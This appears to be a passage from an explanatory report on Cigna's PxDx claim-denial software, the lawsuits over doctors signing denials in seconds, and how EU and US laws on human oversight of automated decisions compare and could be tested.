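Refusing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At five minutes each, it would take 25,000 hours, or about two months of full-time work for 75 doctors. One director refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, or around 3,000 per working day. Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, but gave no figure of its own. Even if the true average were ten times as long, a director would have had only 12 seconds to look at each claim.

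Former employees told ProPublica that Cigna's medical directors saw no patient records. Cigna says the directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. On either account, they saw little that the software had not already used. They could confirm that a diagnosis was not on the list of accepted ones, a check that software rarely gets wrong, but they couldn't tell whether the patient needed the test, and more time with the same information would hardly have helped.

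The case of Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, shows why the records matter. A $350 blood test confirmed his doctor's suspicion that he lacked vitamin D, but Cigna refused to pay for it. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor reviewed his record and judged that the test had been necessary. The second Cigna doctor had apparently consulted the records, so access to them was not enough. The outside doctor's independence from Cigna may explain the different decision, but one case can't establish that.

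**Competence** is the least disputed condition because the directors were qualified doctors, though their training makes little difference if they don't use it in a review. California law also requires the reviewer to be competent in the specific clinical issue, and the patients suing Cigna allege that no such doctor reviewed their claims.

Cigna says the directors could approve a denial if they agreed with it, which implies that they also had the authority to refuse. Neither ProPublica's report nor Cigna's statement to the court gives the number of denials they declined to sign. As with doctors' override rates, even a number close to zero would not show whether the directors were checking the denials.

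The directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. ProPublica describes no comparable score for how many of their denials were right. Cigna saved money on each denial and faced little risk of having to reverse it, since it estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

Because so few patients appeal, the refusals may also look more accurate than they are. Suppose 10% of the 300,000 refusals were wrong, and 5% of patients appealed, regardless of whether their refusal was wrong. Even if every justified appeal succeeded, Cigna would reverse 1,500 refusals, or 0.5% of the total, and the other 28,500 wrong ones would stand.

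In the same 100 hours, doctors could have reviewed 750 randomly chosen refusals for eight minutes each, with the patient's file open. If 10% of those refusals had been wrong, Cigna would have known that the share among all refusals was probably between 8% and 12%. It would also have known which entries on the list caused the most mistakes. Reviewing a sample would not have satisfied a law requiring a doctor to review every refusal, and patients outside the sample would still have had to appeal.

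### The lawsuits

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used PxDx. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that the plans' wording rules out letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

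The ruling has limits. At that stage, a judge generally assumes what the plaintiffs allege is true and decides only whether they could win if so. The judge also based the decision on the wording of Cigna's plans and didn't specify how long a director must spend on a claim.

Cigna won on other points. The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Cigna also presented evidence that three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, had never had a claim go through PxDx. The patients offered nothing to contradict it, so those three could no longer challenge the system. The remaining claims were that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and, for two patients, had broken California's unfair competition law.

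As of August 2026, no court had decided whether PxDx was lawful. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, partly using technology-assisted review. The two sides asked for a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the patients to apply to represent a wider class, with arguments on that question continuing until March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit, Snyder v. Cigna, is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases share witness interviews.

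### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known general duty of human oversight is in the European Union's AI Act and applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or built into medical devices. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The people responsible must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

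They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, because someone can be aware of the bias and still follow a wrong suggestion. Similarly, most of Lijo's AI reviewers acknowledged a warning and then checked nothing.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles explicitly cover competence and authority, and partly cover access to the evidence. "Support" could be read to include enough time, but neither article mentions a reviewer's incentives. Deployers must also keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. If those logs recorded when a reviewer opened and approved each item, an inspector could calculate the average time per decision, as journalists did from Cigna's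 records.

Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to police, border, migration or asylum authorities where it is legally considered disproportionate, and it doesn't specify how carefully each person must check the match.

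None of these duties applies yet. The original Act would have applied Article 14 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay that would end once the supporting standards were ready. Legislators instead set fixed dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the sensitive purposes the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that AI medical devices are in the later group. The regulation also weakened a duty on staff competence, so organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure it.

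Technical standards could still make Article 14 more specific, because a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act they cover. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. These bodies published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

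Article 14 would probably not apply to a system like PxDx in Europe in any case. The Act's introductory text excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and its list of high-risk uses in health insurance covers risk assessment and pricing, not claim denials.

### Data protection, state insurance laws and medical software

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would be more likely to cover such a system, because it applies to any automated processing of personal data, whether or not it involves AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions exist for contracts, consent and specific laws, but in most of those cases the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

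The word "solely" creates a loophole, since a company could add a signature and argue that a person had decided. European regulators tried to close it in guidelines finalised in 2018. Under these, someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must provide meaningful oversight, not a token gesture, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, ruling in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

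Several US states have recently passed laws on insurers' software. California's, in force since January 2025, covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so Cigna's argument that PxDx is not an algorithm would make little difference. Under that law, only a licensed professional may decide that care is not medically necessary, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. Maryland also bars software from denying care, and Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgement. California's deadlines for decisions set a maximum time for review but no minimum. State insurance laws generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, which leaves out many Americans.

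The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software itself. Congress exempted some decision-support programs from regulation as medical devices, provided that health professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation and do not have to rely primarily on it. The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, explains how developers can meet this condition. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so the chest X-ray products need clearance. The 2022 version of the guidance also excluded software for urgent decisions from the exemption, partly because people short of time are more prone to automation bias. That exclusion comes closer to a rule about time than anything in the other laws, but it covers only urgent cases, and a doctor with 200 non-urgent recommendations to review by the end of the day may be just as short of time.

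| Rule | Minimum time or maximum volume | Test of whether reviewers catch errors |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | None | None |
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | None | None |
| State insurance laws in California, Maryland and Arizona | None | None, though California and Maryland require periodic reviews of the software |
| FDA guidance on decision support | None | None |

### Are such laws worth having?

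In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. As a result, he argued, the policies give false assurance that makes flawed systems easier to adopt, and they shift the blame for those systems' mistakes onto the person at the end of the process. Naito adds that duties like the one in Article 14 assume reviewers have the capacity to examine everything they approve. Naito also cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame without having real control.

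PxDx fits this criticism in part. Medical review was required throughout the years Cigna used the system, but the requirement did not prevent thousands of denials. The doctors' names were on the letters, although the company had designed the list and kept the scorecards. However, the patients sued Cigna and not the doctors, so the company did not shift all the responsibility.

The lawsuit is also the best evidence for defenders of oversight laws, who say the laws establish who is responsible. The patients' strongest claim survived because the plans had promised a decision by a medical director. The patients could not have made that claim if the plans had said that software would decide. But the promise took years to help anyone. One plaintiff received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, and says he learned what this meant only from the 2023 article.

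Another defence is that regulators could make the duty testable. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for organisations that use AI agents. The organisation sets a reliability target, finds the rule that meets it while sending the fewest cases to a person, and then tests that rule on new cases. In a trial on 750 audits of patient records, two AI models were almost equally accurate alone (72.8% and 72.5%), but to reach a target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other only 29.6%. A law that fixed one share of cases for human review would therefore suit some systems badly. The method also relies on an assumption about how well human reviewers perform, which is the main thing in doubt for a system like PxDx.

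A regulator could measure how often directors catch wrongful denials by having insurers add invented claims to the batches. The files for these claims would clearly justify the test, and the insurer would count how many of the denials a director stops. If a director signed 30 of them in a row, the regulator could be 95% confident that the director catches fewer than about 10% of such errors. The invented claims would have to be indistinguishable from real ones, and someone independent would have to choose them, because an insurer could pass easily by planting only absurd mistakes.

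Green's own proposal is similar, and would require agencies to show evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before adopting it. Critics and defenders can therefore agree on testing. They still disagree about untested duties, and every duty in the table is untested. Such duties are useful if the alternative is no review, but harmful if signing every item replaces a check that would have found more errors, such as a careful review of 750 refusals.
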